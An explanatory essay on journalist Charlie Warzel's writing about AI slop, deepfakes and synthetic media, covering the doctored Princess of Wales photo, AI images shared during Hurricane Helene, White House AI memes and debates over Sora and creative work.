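# Charlie Warzel on AI slop, synthetic media and the information ecosystem

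## Who is Charlie Warzel, and how did he come to write about AI fakes?

Charlie Warzel is an American journalist who covers technology and internet culture for *The Atlantic* and hosts its video podcast, *Galaxy Brain*. Since 2018 he has written repeatedly about what happens to public life when anyone can fabricate a convincing picture, recording or news story. His emphasis has shifted in that time. The people he interviewed in 2018 feared forgeries good enough to start a war. By 2024 he was writing that the harm had come early and in a less dramatic form: people had grown suspicious of everything they saw online, and many shared fakes without caring whether they were real.

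Warzel graduated from Hamilton College in 2010 and became a researcher for NBC News in Washington, where he fetched a lot of coffee, as he told Esposito (2021) in *Maybe the kind of reform that we want comes from creators*. He covered digital media for the trade magazine *Adweek*, then spent about seven years at BuzzFeed. *The New York Times* then hired him as a writer-at-large in its Opinion section. He was lead writer of its Privacy Project and co-wrote an investigation of smartphone location tracking that made him a finalist for a 2020 Livingston Award, according to his publisher's biography, Penguin Random House's *Charlie Warzel*. In April 2021 he left to write his own newsletter, Galaxy Brain, on Substack. That November he became a contributing writer at *The Atlantic*, where he continued the newsletter and later became a staff writer on technology, as Editor & Publisher reported. The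 video podcast of the same name, The Atlantic's *Galaxy Brain*, began in November 2025. He told the media reporter Peter Kafka in StationLM's *The Internet’s Let-It-Rip Era, With The Atlantic's Charlie Warzel* (2026) that he wanted to learn what YouTube rewards by working under its rules. He traced the idea to BuzzFeed, where reporters covered the platforms while also depending on them for their living.

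### The terms, and where "slop" came from

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video in response to a request. Synthetic media means images, sound or video that software has generated or substantially altered, whatever their quality or purpose. A deepfake is synthetic media that convincingly shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. AI slop is low-quality AI-generated content that people make in bulk, with little effort or checking.

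Unlike a deepfake, slop does not have to convince anybody. The standard example is "Shrimp Jesus", a family of surreal AI images that spread on Facebook in 2024. In *Shrimp, slop, spam*, DiResta writes that such a picture reaches a person because the platform pushes it, a friend shares it in disbelief, or an older relative thinks it is real or just likes it as art.

Scattered uses of "slop" for AI output go back at least to 2022, Deni Ellis Béchard writes in Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle*. A poet and technologist who posts under the name "deepfates" popularized it in 2024 as a term for unwanted AI-generated content. Shortly afterwards the software developer Simon Willison took it up on his blog, but applied it to AI output only "if it's mindlessly generated and thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it". In *Spam, junk … slop?*, Willison recalls that before the word "spam" was in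 general use, not everyone understood that sending unwanted marketing messages was bad behaviour. He hoped "slop" would help people see that publishing unreviewed AI text was bad behaviour too. The word caught on, and by the summer of 2026 LinkedIn had a button marked "Seems Like AI Slop", according to a headline in 404 Media's *AI Slop* coverage.

Béchard complains that people now use the word "slop" for anything involving AI, and he points out that cheap printing also produced rubbish. Samuel Johnson's 1755 dictionary gives "grubstreet", after the London district of hack writers, as a term for inferior work. But Béchard grants that AI slop is different because it now costs almost nothing to make, while it uses up everyone else's attention and makes them work at doubting what they see.

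Warzel's main concern is that doubt. The information ecosystem is the platforms, publishers, users and incentives that determine what people see and believe. Shared reality is a body of basic facts that people accept in common even when they disagree politically. According to the listing for The Atlantic's *Galaxy Brain*, people "can no longer agree upon a consensus reality".

### From Facebook's metrics to the "infocalypse"

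Warzel came to the subject through a 2013 story about why Facebook showed users how many people had liked a post but not how many had seen it. The ratio was embarrassing, since a hundred thousand people might see a post and nine might like it. The story annoyed Facebook, and he ended up talking to the head engineer of its News Feed about what the company chose to prioritize. He told Esposito that this was his first inkling that platforms "aren't neutral" and that engineers build them to push people in particular directions. He went on to cover harassment campaigns, the alt-right and the pro-Trump media. Around 2017 or 2018, while reading about Americans who made a business of wholly invented news sites, he came to think that people should not be connected at such a scale at all. He added that nobody would ever fully separate what the platforms do from what people are like anyway.

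*He Predicted the 2016 Fake News Crisis* (Warzel, 2018), published on 12 February 2018, brought AI into Warzel's reporting on misinformation. It profiled Aviv Ovadya, an MIT-trained engineer who was then chief technologist at the University of Michigan's Center for Social Media Responsibility. A few weeks before the 2016 election, Ovadya had given technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area a presentation titled "Infocalypse". He argued that platforms that reward clicks, shares and advertising will fill up with misleading material because it earns more of all three. Employees of the big companies largely ignored him. By the time Warzel interviewed him, Ovadya had moved on to what would happen when the tools for faking evidence became cheap and easy to use.

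Ovadya used the term "diplomacy manipulation" for forging a clip of, say, a leader declaring nuclear war, which need only be good enough to provoke a reckless response. In "polity simulation", bots posing as constituents compete with real ones for a legislator's attention. A crude version of this had happened the summer before, when more than a million fake accounts flooded a US regulator's public comments on net neutrality. "Automated laser phishing" meant software that studies what your friends post and then writes to you in their style. Ovadya thought that if every piece of spam looked like a message from someone you know, you would give up on your inbox, and that people would give up on news if it all became like that. He called this "reality apathy".

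Warzel also interviewed Renée DiResta, a researcher of computational propaganda, who made a different point that has aged better than the scenarios. She said people can do damage without making a fake video, because they only have to "point to the fact that the tech exists" to make genuine evidence deniable. Her example was Donald Trump, who had recently denied that the voice on the *Access Hollywood* tape was his. Researchers call the benefit to whoever denies the evidence the liar's dividend, and it requires only that the public has heard of good fakes.

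In 2018 all this was conjecture and a few anecdotes, and Warzel wrote that it was virtually impossible to build a trustworthy model of the effects of unfinished technology. Ovadya opens his article *What's Worse Than Fake News?* by asking which hurts civilization more, "no one believing anything, or everyone believing lies", and leaves the question open. Warzel also pursued the topic on television in "The Future of Fakes", an episode of the Netflix series *Follow This* that Hamilton College describes as an investigation of audio and video manipulation.

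In August 2022, Warzel was himself criticized for using AI. He had illustrated an edition of his *Atlantic* newsletter about Alex Jones, the conspiracy broadcaster behind Infowars, using Midjourney, a program that turns written descriptions into pictures. His prompt described Jones in an American office under fluorescent lights, and the caption credited the software. An artist noticed the caption and complained on Twitter that a national magazine was using a computer program when it could have paid an illustrator. The complaint went viral, and people blamed Warzel. The image had fooled nobody, because the caption disclosed how it was made. The objection was about illustrators' work and pay, which the 2018 article hadn't discussed.

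### The photograph of the Princess of Wales

Warzel wrote his best-known statement of the problem, "Kate Middleton and the End of Shared Reality", in response to a family snapshot. *The Atlantic* published it in March 2024.

In January of that year Kensington Palace, the office of the Prince and Princess of Wales, announced that the princess was in hospital for planned abdominal surgery and would be away from public duties until Easter. The palace promised updates only when there was "significant new information to share", Fortune (2024) reported. She had made no public appearance since Christmas Day. Rumours grew through February, before any doctored image had appeared. Spanish media reported that she had been in a coma, and the palace, which normally ignores gossip, issued on-the-record statements in reply. The American site TMZ published a grainy picture of her in a car, but the British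 press declined to run it.

On 10 March, Mother's Day in Britain, the palace released a photograph of Kate seated among her three smiling children, which it said Prince William had taken in Windsor that week. By the end of the day the image had almost 50 million views on X, according to *Why news organizations retracted the Princess of Wales photo* (Melley, 2024). People who zoomed in found that Princess Charlotte's left hand and the sleeve of her sweater did not line up. By early evening the Associated Press, Getty, Reuters and Agence France-Presse had all withdrawn the picture. The AP issued a "photo kill", an instruction to clients to delete an image, explaining that "the source has manipulated the image". The next day a message signed by Kate apologized and said that, like many amateur photographers, she occasionally experimented with editing.

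In a passage that the Columbia Journalism Review quoted, Warzel wrote that experts had long thought synthetic media might become so good that people would struggle "to believe anything they didn't witness themselves". To him, the portrait showed that this era "isn't forthcoming. We're living in it." He was struck by how ordinary it felt, and described "a pervasive, low-grade disorientation, suspicion, and distrust" rather than panic.

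The photograph was probably not made with AI, though. Forensic specialists told Putterman (2024), in *Princess Kate’s altered photo*, that it looked like rudimentary editing. Cole Whitecotton of the National Center for Media Forensics thought somebody had combined several shots to get the best version of each face, which is common practice, and saw nothing malicious in it. Such composites may count as synthetic media under the broad definition, but people were making them long before generative AI.

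DiResta's 2018 remark largely explains why the photo set off the kind of doubt that experts had expected from deepfakes. People used to take a crooked sleeve as a sign of clumsy retouching. A viewer who knows that software can invent a whole family portrait sees several possible explanations and can't choose between them by looking harder. Even experts couldn't entirely rule out synthetic content. Mounir Ibrahim of Truepic, a company that makes tools for verifying images, told Putterman it was "not impossible" that parts such as the background were synthetic. The palace did not release an unedited original, which would have helped a great deal.

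The news agencies' vocabulary probably made matters worse. The AP's rules forbid even the removal of red eye, which, as Whitecotton noted, many phones now do automatically. By that standard, many honest family pictures are manipulated. The AP also said there was no suggestion that the image was fake, but a reader who sees that the world's main agencies have "killed" a picture of a missing princess is unlikely to think the issue is editorial standards.

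### Was the public right to be suspicious?

The most direct reply to Warzel came within days, from Jon Allsop in his newsletter for the *Columbia Journalism Review*. Allsop admired parts of the essay but doubted the lesson it drew. He thought the affair illustrated two old truths, that bad public relations is destructive and that the royal family is inscrutable. The palace had broken its habit of ignoring gossip, offered little real information, and then released an obviously edited picture that it would not properly explain. The royals had also concealed illness before. In 1951 George VI had a cancer operation so secret that he may not have known all the details himself. Photoshop was in its fourth decade and had never caused the mass confusion that experts predicted at its release. Allsop thought it a "safe bet" that the edits would have caused a ruckus without any talk of AI, though he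 allowed that the newest tools might prove worse.

His view has some historical support. Composite portraits were common enough in the nineteenth century that many group photographs of Victoria's family are likely composites, according to The Conversation. *Kate-Gate revisited*, a scholarly essay on the affair, compares the memes with prints from the 1760s that attacked George III's mother, Augusta, and the minister Lord Bute. The prints used emblems that anonymous makers could copy quickly.

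On 22 March, Kate announced in a video that she had cancer and was having chemotherapy. Several newspaper columnists said the public should be ashamed. Two days later, The Philadelphia Inquirer's column *Don't blame 'stupid people on the internet' for palace's Princess Kate lies* took the opposite view. Most ordinary people online had been saying that she must be more seriously ill than the palace let on, and they had been right.

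This is a good objection, and it weakens the essay as an account of causes, because people who stop believing an institution that gives misleading information are showing sound judgment. It does less damage to Warzel's description of the mood. The *Inquirer* columnist also declared, based on the woman's appearance, that a shopping video published by TMZ clearly did not show Kate, and wrote of no longer knowing whom to believe. A professional journalist was accepting and rejecting footage by eye, which is more or less the condition Warzel had described. It is harder to say whether AI had much to do with it. Allsop's safe bet is a guess about what would have happened in March 2024 if nobody had heard of deepfakes, and Warzel's diagnosis depends on a guess of the same kind. One royal scandal cannot settle the question, which requires experiments on trust.

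The episode is evidence against one of the 2018 predictions, Ovadya's expectation that people would give up. Instead they spent days examining a child's cuff, and television anchors asked horticulturalists whether the plant in the background was too leafy for the season. Marie Le Conte found this encouraging, writing in The New World that if people had merely shrugged at a heavily edited picture, it would have meant "the war had been lost".

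Warzel's explanation for all that energy had little to do with image software. "Conspiracy culture is just kind of the way we talk on the internet now," he said in an interview for The Ink's *We're all conspiracy theorists now*. He had started writing about Kate because so few stories reach everybody any more, and he wanted to know what people were doing when they made conspiratorial memes about her. He thought much of it was "lighthearted winking", with people cheekily applying the style of Infowars to celebrities, much as the *National Enquirer* and other tabloids used to do for them.

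This is slightly at odds with the essay. Someone who posts a joke about a body double may not have lost touch with reality, so the number of Kate theories is poor evidence of how many people believed one. But a joke looks the same as a sincere accusation once a stranger reposts it, and people who talk this way for fun get used to not asking whether something is true. On another podcast, StationLM's *Offline with Jon Favreau*, Warzel said, "Gossip is just sort of like how we process the world now," and then mimicked the attitude: "whatever I think feels good, feels true." When hurricanes struck the United States later in 2024, he had a case in which the fakes really were made with AI.

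## Why, in his account, do people share political AI images they know are fake?

In August 2024, Warzel published an essay in *The Atlantic* called "The MAGA Aesthetic Is AI Slop". It opened with fake images from that summer's presidential campaign, including Taylor Swift's fans endorsing Donald Trump en masse and Kamala Harris standing before a crowd of communists. According to Index on Censorship's *Memes the new frontier of American propaganda* (2025), Trump had posted such images himself, and his supporters responded to the Harris picture with others showing her in Soviet dress or with Stalin. Because Stalin died eleven years before Harris was born, nobody was expected to believe the pictures of them together.

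Until then, most of the worry about AI and elections had been about deception. Before the New Hampshire primary, for example, Democrats received a robocall that imitated Joe Biden's voice and told them not to vote. Such a call works only if it fools the listener, but people could enjoy the Harris pictures while knowing that software had made them. Alex Mahadevan, who directs the media literacy programme MediaWise, said such images are "not designed to deceive the viewer" but to push a political message. They had also just become easier to make. OpenAI barred its users from generating pictures of public figures, but X had launched an image generator with fewer limits. When NPR (2024) tried it in mid-August, it produced images of Trump and Harris holding guns and of people stuffing ballot boxes.

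### The girl with the puppy

Hurricane Helene struck the south-eastern United States in late September 2024, and Hurricane Milton hit Florida less than two weeks later. Warzel wrote about what he saw online during the storms in *I’m running out of ways to explain how bad this is*, which the Anchorage Daily News reprinted. Republican politicians had shared an AI-generated image of a little girl holding a puppy while supposedly fleeing Helene. Other users soon pointed out that it was fake, but Amy Kremer, who represents Georgia on the Republican National Committee, left it up. She wrote that she didn't know where the photo came from "and honestly, it doesn't matter", because it was "emblematic of the trauma and pain people are living through right now".

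Jason Koebler, who had spent a year covering similar images on Facebook, had already written about the same picture in 404 Media's *Hurricane Helene and the ‘Fuck It’ Era of AI-Generated Slop*. He was disheartened this time that some people understood the girl was AI-generated and did not care, because she captured "a vibe that is useful to them politically", which was that Biden, Harris and FEMA, the federal disaster agency, had botched the response and little girls were suffering for it. Warzel summarized Koebler's view as that people now use AI images "to convey whatever partisan message suits the moment, regardless of truth", and repeated the phrase the following June as his own finding. Warzel also credited the journalist Parker Molloy, who had collected screenshots of people admitting that the image was AI while insisting it was "real on some deeper level". Americans had spread plenty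 of lies about vaccines during the pandemic, but Warzel thought it was new that people "aren't even trying to hide the provenance of their bullshit".

Kremer's reply is weaker evidence than either man suggests. She wrote it after sharing the picture, so it explains why she left the fake up, but not why she posted it. She may well have thought it was a photograph. Strangers had also just corrected her in public, which gives a politician a motive to say the mistake did not matter. Molloy's screenshots cannot show how common the attitude was, because people who quietly deleted the image would not appear in them.

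But this is still an odd defence. A cartoonist could have drawn the same girl as a symbol of the disaster, and nobody would have complained. The picture moved people because it looked like a photograph of a child who existed, and Kremer wanted to keep that effect after giving up the claim that the picture was real.

Most of the falsehoods in the essay had nothing to do with generative AI. Alex Jones said the government had aimed the hurricanes at the East Coast as "weather weapons". Accounts on X posted photographs of condensation trails as proof that planes were spraying Florida to make it rain harder. One verified account reposted a months-old video of a computer-generated tornado, which drew 662,000 views before it came down. Trump, J. D. Vance and Fox News repeated the claim that FEMA was offering only $750 in total to people who had lost their homes, when $750 is an immediate payment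 for basics such as food and water. Elon Musk claimed without evidence that FEMA was seizing supplies, in a post with more than 40 million views.

The consequences included credible threats against the federal government, among them calls to send militias to confront FEMA, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism. The institute found overt antisemitic hate in 30 percent of the X posts about the storms that it analysed, some of it directed at the mayor of Asheville and FEMA's director of public affairs. Warzel reports that the posts had 17.1 million views by 7 October. FEMA's administrator, Deanne Criswell, said relief would suffer if her staff became too frightened to go out. In Pensacola, an assistant fire chief complained in a livestream that he had no time "to chase down every Facebook rumor".

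On the evidence Warzel gives, the danger to relief workers came from plain assertions, several of them by very famous people, and not from the AI picture of the girl with the puppy. He does not say the picture caused it, but he presents the picture and the militias as one story, so a reader could easily conclude that generated images were to blame.

### Why he gave up on "misinformation"

Warzel found the word "misinformation" too technical and, after almost a decade of Trump, too political. He also thought it misrepresented the purpose of the material by implying that somebody is trying to change somebody else's mind. He took a different explanation from Mike Caulfield, a researcher at the University of Washington, who argues that most misinformation is "offered as a service for people to maintain their beliefs" when the evidence contradicts those beliefs.

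Someone who thinks global warming is a hoax, for example, has to explain why two huge hurricanes arrived within a fortnight. They can avoid the problem by believing that the government made the storms or that the forecasters are liars. Warzel quotes an X user who called meteorologists liars. Warzel lists journalists, election workers, scientists, doctors and first responders as targets of the same hostility, because they all have to describe the world as it is. He called this hostility "a cultural assault on any person or institution that operates in reality".

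This puts much more responsibility on the audience. Warzel describes the people who consume and pass on the lies as "not helpless dupes but willing participants". If he is right, fact-checking will not do much for someone like Kremer, who had already seen the correction and shrugged it off.

### The justification machine

Warzel and Caulfield (2025) developed the idea in *The Internet Is Worse Than a Brainwashing Machine*, an essay for the fourth anniversary of the attack on the US Capitol. They write that people had argued since the 2016 election about whether fake news changes beliefs and so threatens democracy, or is just harmless junk for partisans. They propose that bad information can be powerful without changing anyone's mind, because it lets people keep beliefs they should give up.

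In their account, people are natural "evidence foragers" who look for material that supports what they already think. Foraging used to take some work, such as reading into a subject or finding a real expert. Now anyone can publish, and platforms reward whoever gets a response, so somebody will always rush to meet the demand for a rationale. They call this system a "justification machine".

On 6 January 2021, Trump's supporters could watch live video of a pro-Trump mob breaking into the Capitol. Within hours they had reasons to think it was something else. A pastor tweeted that Jake Angeli, the "QAnon Shaman", was part of an antifa stunt, and Eric Trump liked the tweet. Others shared a real photograph of Angeli at a Black Lives Matter protest, cropped to remove his QAnon sign. Influencers decided that another man's tattoo was a hammer and sickle. Conspiracy theorists noticed that an NPR live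 blog about the riot had a time stamp from before it began, but overlooked that NPR had been updating the same post all day. For a while, the rioters were peaceful tourists in one version and violent leftists in another. Eventually people combined the two, claiming that antifa and the "deep state" had lured peaceful Trump supporters inside.

In a *Washington Post* poll of December 2023, 25 percent of respondents thought it definitely or probably true that FBI operatives had organized and encouraged the attack, and another 26 percent were unsure. Warzel and Caulfield use the poll to show how well the machine works, but it also blurs their distinction between persuading people and helping them keep the beliefs they already have. Somebody who accepts the FBI story in order to go on trusting Trump has been persuaded of something new and false, and that new belief protects an old one. The poll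 doesn't show how many respondents went looking for the story and how many simply heard it and believed it.

Caulfield's theory has a bigger difficulty with AI images, because it depends on evidence, or at least on what people take for evidence. The cropped photograph of Angeli could calm a doubt because the viewer thought it showed something real. Nobody can settle a doubt with a picture they know a computer invented. Kremer already thought people were suffering, and she shared the girl with the puppy to express that, not to prove that FEMA had failed. The hurricane essay has a better phrase for this, a "world-building project, where feel is always greater than real", but that is a different explanation from Caulfield's, and Warzel tends to treat them as one. One could stretch Caulfield's idea to fit by arguing that a vivid picture helps sustain a conviction, but then almost anything a partisan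 enjoys looking at would count as justification.

Warzel came closer to the missing part of the explanation in Galaxy Brain's *America’s Slide Toward Simulated Democracy with Eliot Higgins* (2025). Higgins founded Bellingcat, a group that investigates wars and crimes using public material such as satellite images. He argued that a democracy has to establish what is true, debate it, and hold powerful people to account. Newspapers, parliaments and courts used to do most of this. Now much of it happens on platforms that reward attention and sort people into what he called "virtual cults", which don't need a leader. A man whose family won't talk to him and whose colleagues think he is weird can go online and be a hero. Warzel added that breaking with such a group is psychologically painful.

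AI images did not come up in the conversation. But if people post partly to belong, a fake serves that purpose as well as a real photograph, and taking it down after the other side complains looks like giving in. Higgins also said that people in these communities don't reject the idea of checking facts but perform an imitation of it. That describes the amateur analysts of tattoos and time stamps very well, but not Kremer, who made no show of checking at all.

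Other writers have offered simpler explanations. Ryan Milner, who studies internet culture at the College of Charleston, told NPR in *What's behind the Trump administration's immigration memes?* (2025) that the administration's posts appeal to people who enjoy the cruelty, and "especially how it causes people to freak out". On this view, fact-checkers' objections add to the enjoyment. This explains why people share images they know are fake more directly than a need for reassurance does, at least when they expect a hostile audience. Cost also matters. *The Meme Is the Message*, a study by Chang, Chen and colleagues of 239,526 Instagram images about the 2024 election, points out that generative AI makes it cheaper for citizens to take part in politics with pictures.

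### People who were fooled, and people on the other side

Warzel's reporting includes people who were deceived. He says many users took the hurricane conspiracy theories "as gospel", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they were not dupes. The same problem appears in his sequel about the Los Angeles immigration protests of June 2025, *I’m Running Out of Ways to Explain How Bad This Is (Again)*. The protests were mostly civil and confined to a few areas. Warzel spent days on X, Truth Social and Rumble, where users presented the whole city as a war zone and used AI images of smouldering streets to show destruction that had not happened. On TikTok, one of the top results for "Los Angeles curfew" was an AI video of a looted city in which the word "curfew" appeared as "ciuftew".

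Warzel thought the fakery was obvious and wrote that it was "not clear that this matters" to those sharing it, a more careful claim than the one he made in October. But a person who searches for a curfew may want to know whether it is safe to go out, and Warzel says that some Americans did come to believe the city was a hellscape. His account works best for people who knowingly share a fake, and explains little about those who see it next and may not know it is fake. Axios' *The first AI-era war is a "slopaganda" battle to control memes* (2026) reports that some of this cheap viral material has convinced influencers of conspiracy theories, and influencers are well placed to convince others.

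The habit is not limited to one party, though the hurricane essay reads as if it were. The joint essay with Caulfield describes how anti-Trump influencers and liberal cable channels kept showing people leaving Trump's rallies early during the 2024 campaign. The footage was real, but it helped Democrats go on believing, wrongly, that he was unpopular and bound to lose. In the Los Angeles essay, Warzel concedes that someone who relied on Bluesky or MSNBC could also get a skewed picture, and that decades of social media have probably shaped his own view. But he insists, without giving any figures, that the two sides are not equal, because right-wing media has a disproportionate presence and its personalities "have no problem embracing nonsense AI imagery".

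A better test came in January 2026, when federal agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, an intensive-care nurse who was filming them. Bystanders' videos contradicted the administration's account of the shooting. A few days later, an older video appeared in which Pretti kicked a taillight during a confrontation with agents. Liberals and others who opposed the administration immediately said it was AI, though it was real. In Offline with Jon Favreau's *Can Truth Survive the Trump Era?* (2026), Warzel said these people found the video hard to accept because it slightly complicated the story, not because they had been fooled. He again credited Molloy, who had observed that the liar's dividend used to be a strategy and had become a way for ordinary people to process inconvenient information.

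In this case, people on the left protected a belief by calling real footage fake, the reverse of Caulfield's thesis. Fortune (2026) reported that people shared AI-edited images of the Minneapolis events "across the political spectrum". Radio 1190's *How We All Start Screaming* mentions an AI picture of Pretti helping disabled veterans and another supposedly showing him in drag.

Warzel also found some reason for optimism in Minneapolis. He had written an article called "Believe Your Eyes" after the shooting, and he told Favreau that the bystanders' footage had spread everywhere, even to the golf accounts he follows on Instagram. If people had stopped caring what was real, those videos should have mattered much less.

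### Memes from the White House

The use of such images by people in office does look lopsided. In March 2025 the White House account on X posted a photograph of Virginia Basora-Gonzalez weeping in handcuffs after immigration officers arrested her, then an AI-generated cartoon of the arrest in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. Common Dreams calls pictures of crying targets "a house style of sorts" for the account, which posted an AI-altered photograph of the Democratic congressman Jimmy Gomez that July. 404 Media's *The AI Slop Presidency* counts at least seven AI-made or AI-altered items that the administration put out over one weekend in May, including Trump as pope and Trump as a *Star Wars* character.

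The image of Trump as pope was obviously fake, but in January 2026 the White House posted a realistic picture that falsely showed Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, in tears after her arrest over a protest in Minnesota. Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, had already posted the original photograph. When The Intercept (2026) ran the doctored version through Google's watermark checker, the result indicated that someone had altered it with Google's AI tools, but later checks gave different answers. The White House answered questions by pointing to a post in which Kaelan Dorr, its deputy communications director, wrote, "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue."

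Dorr's reply resembles Kremer's but shows no sympathy. The picture was a deepfake, and calling it a meme makes no difference to anyone who saw only the altered version. Noem's post made the alteration easy to discover, which suggests that the White House was not trying very hard to hide it. Perhaps its followers were meant to know the picture was fake and find it funny, but the joke still depended on humiliating a woman by falsely showing her in tears.

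By then Warzel had begun to describe a government that treats events as content. In Galaxy Brain's *ICE Is Turning Real Conflict Into Viral Content* (2026), released the day after The Intercept's report, he said the worst case that researchers had described to him in 2018 had more or less arrived. He described a "terminally online government" that uses the military to perform for an imagined audience. He cited a YouTube video alleging fraud at Minnesota daycare centres, which set off the events that brought more immigration agents to Minneapolis. His guest, the journalist Ryan Broderick, had just come back from the city and described agents with "a gun in one hand and a phone in the other". Most of the footage they discussed was real, and a government that can stage an arrest has less need to generate images of one, so AI is only part of the problem Warzel describes.

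The number of AI images Trump posted on Truth Social nevertheless rose seven-fold in May 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Inside Donald Trump's AI slopaganda machine* (2026). They included imagined military victories, religious scenes and fantasy building projects. Deepfake expert Henry Ajder called this a "systemic embrace" of a new means of communication. The Bulwark's *The Slop Doctrine* ties the taste for AI imagery partly to the administration's alliance with the technology industry, since support for a policy can become a political identity and then something people perform online. It also suggests that the pictures' filtered, sanitized look is part of their appeal.

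### The Lego war

By then the United States was fighting Iran, and both sides were posting memes. *White House turns to internet memes to promote Iran war* (Landers, 2026) describes how the White House promoted the war with clips from video games, cartoons and films. The best-known material on Iran's side came from Explosive Media, an Iranian company with reportedly fewer than ten employees. It made AI videos in which Lego-style figures of Trump and his circle commit war crimes to a hip-hop soundtrack. The company calls itself independent, but one of its leaders acknowledged that the Iranian government is a "customer", according to Small Wars Journal. On 15 April, Iran's embassy in Tajikistan also reworked an AI picture of Trump as a Jesus-like figure into a video of Jesus punching him into hell, which had more than 17 million views within a day.

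That figure comes from Pursuit's *AI propaganda memes are the unexpected frontline of Trump's war with Iran*, which explains the appeal much as Caulfield might. It argues that such propaganda gives people who already agree "a new ally in their fight" rather than trying to convince anyone of something new. By that reasoning, the justification machine works for Americans who dislike Trump, and a foreign government is among its suppliers.

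Matthew Gault sees the intended audience differently in 404 Media's *Iran Is Winning the AI Slop Propaganda War*. He thinks Trump's videos are aimed at his base and the Iranian ones at the American public at large. A propagandist who wanted only to please existing supporters would have little reason to aim so widely. We can't tell from view counts which account is right, because they don't show what viewers believed beforehand. New Lines Magazine's *Slopaganda Comes of Age* puts the turning point for AI in election campaigns at India's 2024 elections, which ended two months before Warzel wrote about the MAGA aesthetic, so the American right did not start the practice.

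## What does he think mass-produced AI content does to the internet and to creative work?

Warzel's complaint about generative AI extends beyond politics. In August 2025 he watched a Substack interview between Jim Acosta, a former CNN anchor, and an AI version of Joaquin Oliver, a teenager killed in the mass shooting at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida. Oliver's parents had helped build the AI version to campaign for gun control, with a voice and dialogue modelled on his writing and on home videos. In *AI Is a Mass-Delusion Event*, Warzel (2025) describes stiff animation, a voice that rose to a "digital shriek" at moments of excitement, and answers that read like a press release.

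Everyone watching knew the boy was dead, so deception was not the problem. Warzel was "grossed out" by Acosta and angry with the technology companies, but he could not bring himself to judge the parents. Joaquin Oliver's father said his wife talked to the chatbot for hours and loved hearing it say "I love you, Mommy". He also expected the recreated Joaquin to "start having followers". Viewers wrote in the live chat that they weren't sure how to feel. Warzel decided this mixture of "shock, confusion, and ambivalence" was the defining emotion of the generative-AI era.

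Much of the disorientation Warzel describes comes from talk about AI rather than anything AI has made. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the comedian Theo Von that data centres might cover much of the world, or perhaps go into space. Warzel wonders what somebody listening on the drive to the grocery store is supposed to make of that. His evidence for the public mood is thin. It consists of his own reaction, some overheard remarks (a man at a farmers' market joked that AI can't grow blueberries) and a Quinnipiac poll in which 44 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The poll measures pessimism, and people can be pessimistic without being disoriented.

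### "Good enough"

The essay ends with Warzel's fear that generative AI might turn out to be "just good enough", useful to many people without being revolutionary. In that case, he thought, people might "pollute the internet and the planet", rebuild the economy around the technology and hand over much of their thinking to it while waiting for cancer cures that never came. OpenAI had just released GPT-5 to mixed reviews, and early users had caught it making mistakes in simple arithmetic. Warzel saw "little compelling evidence" that the models would improve much further without a research breakthrough.

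"Delusion" now looks like the wrong word for the belief that the models would get much better. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined.

Warzel's argument about pollution still holds as AI improves, because it depends only on cheap, plausible text, pictures and music, which the models of 2025 could already produce. Somebody who wants a thousand web pages to carry advertisements doesn't need a model that can do research mathematics. A better model might write more accurate pages, but the owner has little reason to pay for checking as long as the clicks come in. Warzel called his scenario a tragedy because people would bear these harms and get little back. But if AI makes important discoveries,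 the harms may be worth bearing, though they will still fall on anyone trying to find something out online.

He also complained that Google's AI summaries were "cratering traffic" to the sites they summarize. The web, an archive that people could explore for themselves, was turning into a machine for getting "one canonical answer". The two problems probably make each other worse, since more junk in the search results makes it more sensible to ask a chatbot instead.

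### Sora, Vibes and the value of effort

That autumn Meta and OpenAI each launched a feed made up entirely of AI-generated clips. Meta put Vibes inside its existing AI app. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), published on 30 September, announced a model that made video with matching dialogue and sound, and a social app for using it. Users could put themselves and their friends into the scenes.

In an October response quoted by the magazine Holo, Warzel wrote that Altman was describing "creativity without craft", which meant "the removal of all friction, all agency, and, in turn, all humanity". He thought Altman and the investor Marc Andreessen wanted to close the gap between imagining a thing and having it.

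On this view, removing friction removes agency because people make decisions through the effort of creating something. Someone who draws a picture has to settle hundreds of details that the original idea left open, and often changes the idea along the way, while someone who types a sentence into Sora leaves most of those details to the software. But "all agency" is surely too strong. Users of these tools reject results, rewrite their requests and edit what they get, and a photographer also leaves a great deal to the camera.

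Ben Thompson, who analyses the technology business, argued the other side in Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption*. He had at first found Sora "a parlor trick" and preferred Vibes. Then Sora ranked far above Vibes in the App Store charts, and its fans described spending surprising amounts of time making videos. Thompson decided that he had a blind spot because he makes things for a living and so had no unmet need to make more.

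Thompson's theory divides the life of an idea into creation, substantiation (turning it into a finished work), duplication, distribution and consumption. Writing let people receive an idea without being in the room with whoever had it. The printing press made copies cheap, and the internet did the same for distribution. Substantiation remained the bottleneck, because a person with an idea for a film still had to be able to make it. AI removes that bottleneck, and Thompson asks why he should begrudge other people the ability to make things. He expects a lot of the output to be terrible. But he calls the worry about craft "an easy concern to have when you already have a creative outlet", which is a fair criticism of Warzel, who has one as a staff writer for *The Atlantic*.

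The two men disagree about whether an idea is complete before anybody starts work on it. If it is, Sora saves people drudgery, but if people mostly find out what they mean by making the thing, it takes away the part that mattered. Thompson's favourite precedent, Apple's music program GarageBand, doesn't settle this in his favour. When Steve Jobs introduced the iPad version, he predicted that teenagers would spend hours "teaching themselves about music" with it. A teenager using GarageBand still has to choose what to play, whereas it is less obvious what somebody learns about film from typing a better prompt.

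World of Weird Things' *why the battle of creativity between humans and a.i. is rigged*, a direct reply to Warzel, accepts that slop is taking over the internet but doubts that it stifles creativity. It argues that plenty of talented people are still making things, but the companies that own the platforms push AI output ahead of human work because they have spent billions on AI and need it to look inevitable. The recording app Riverside, for instance, offers podcasters an AI-edited episode before their own raw recording. The article has no figures on how platforms rank the two kinds of work, but the incentive is plausible. The argument is also better than Warzel's because it doesn't depend on proving what a tool does to its user's mind.

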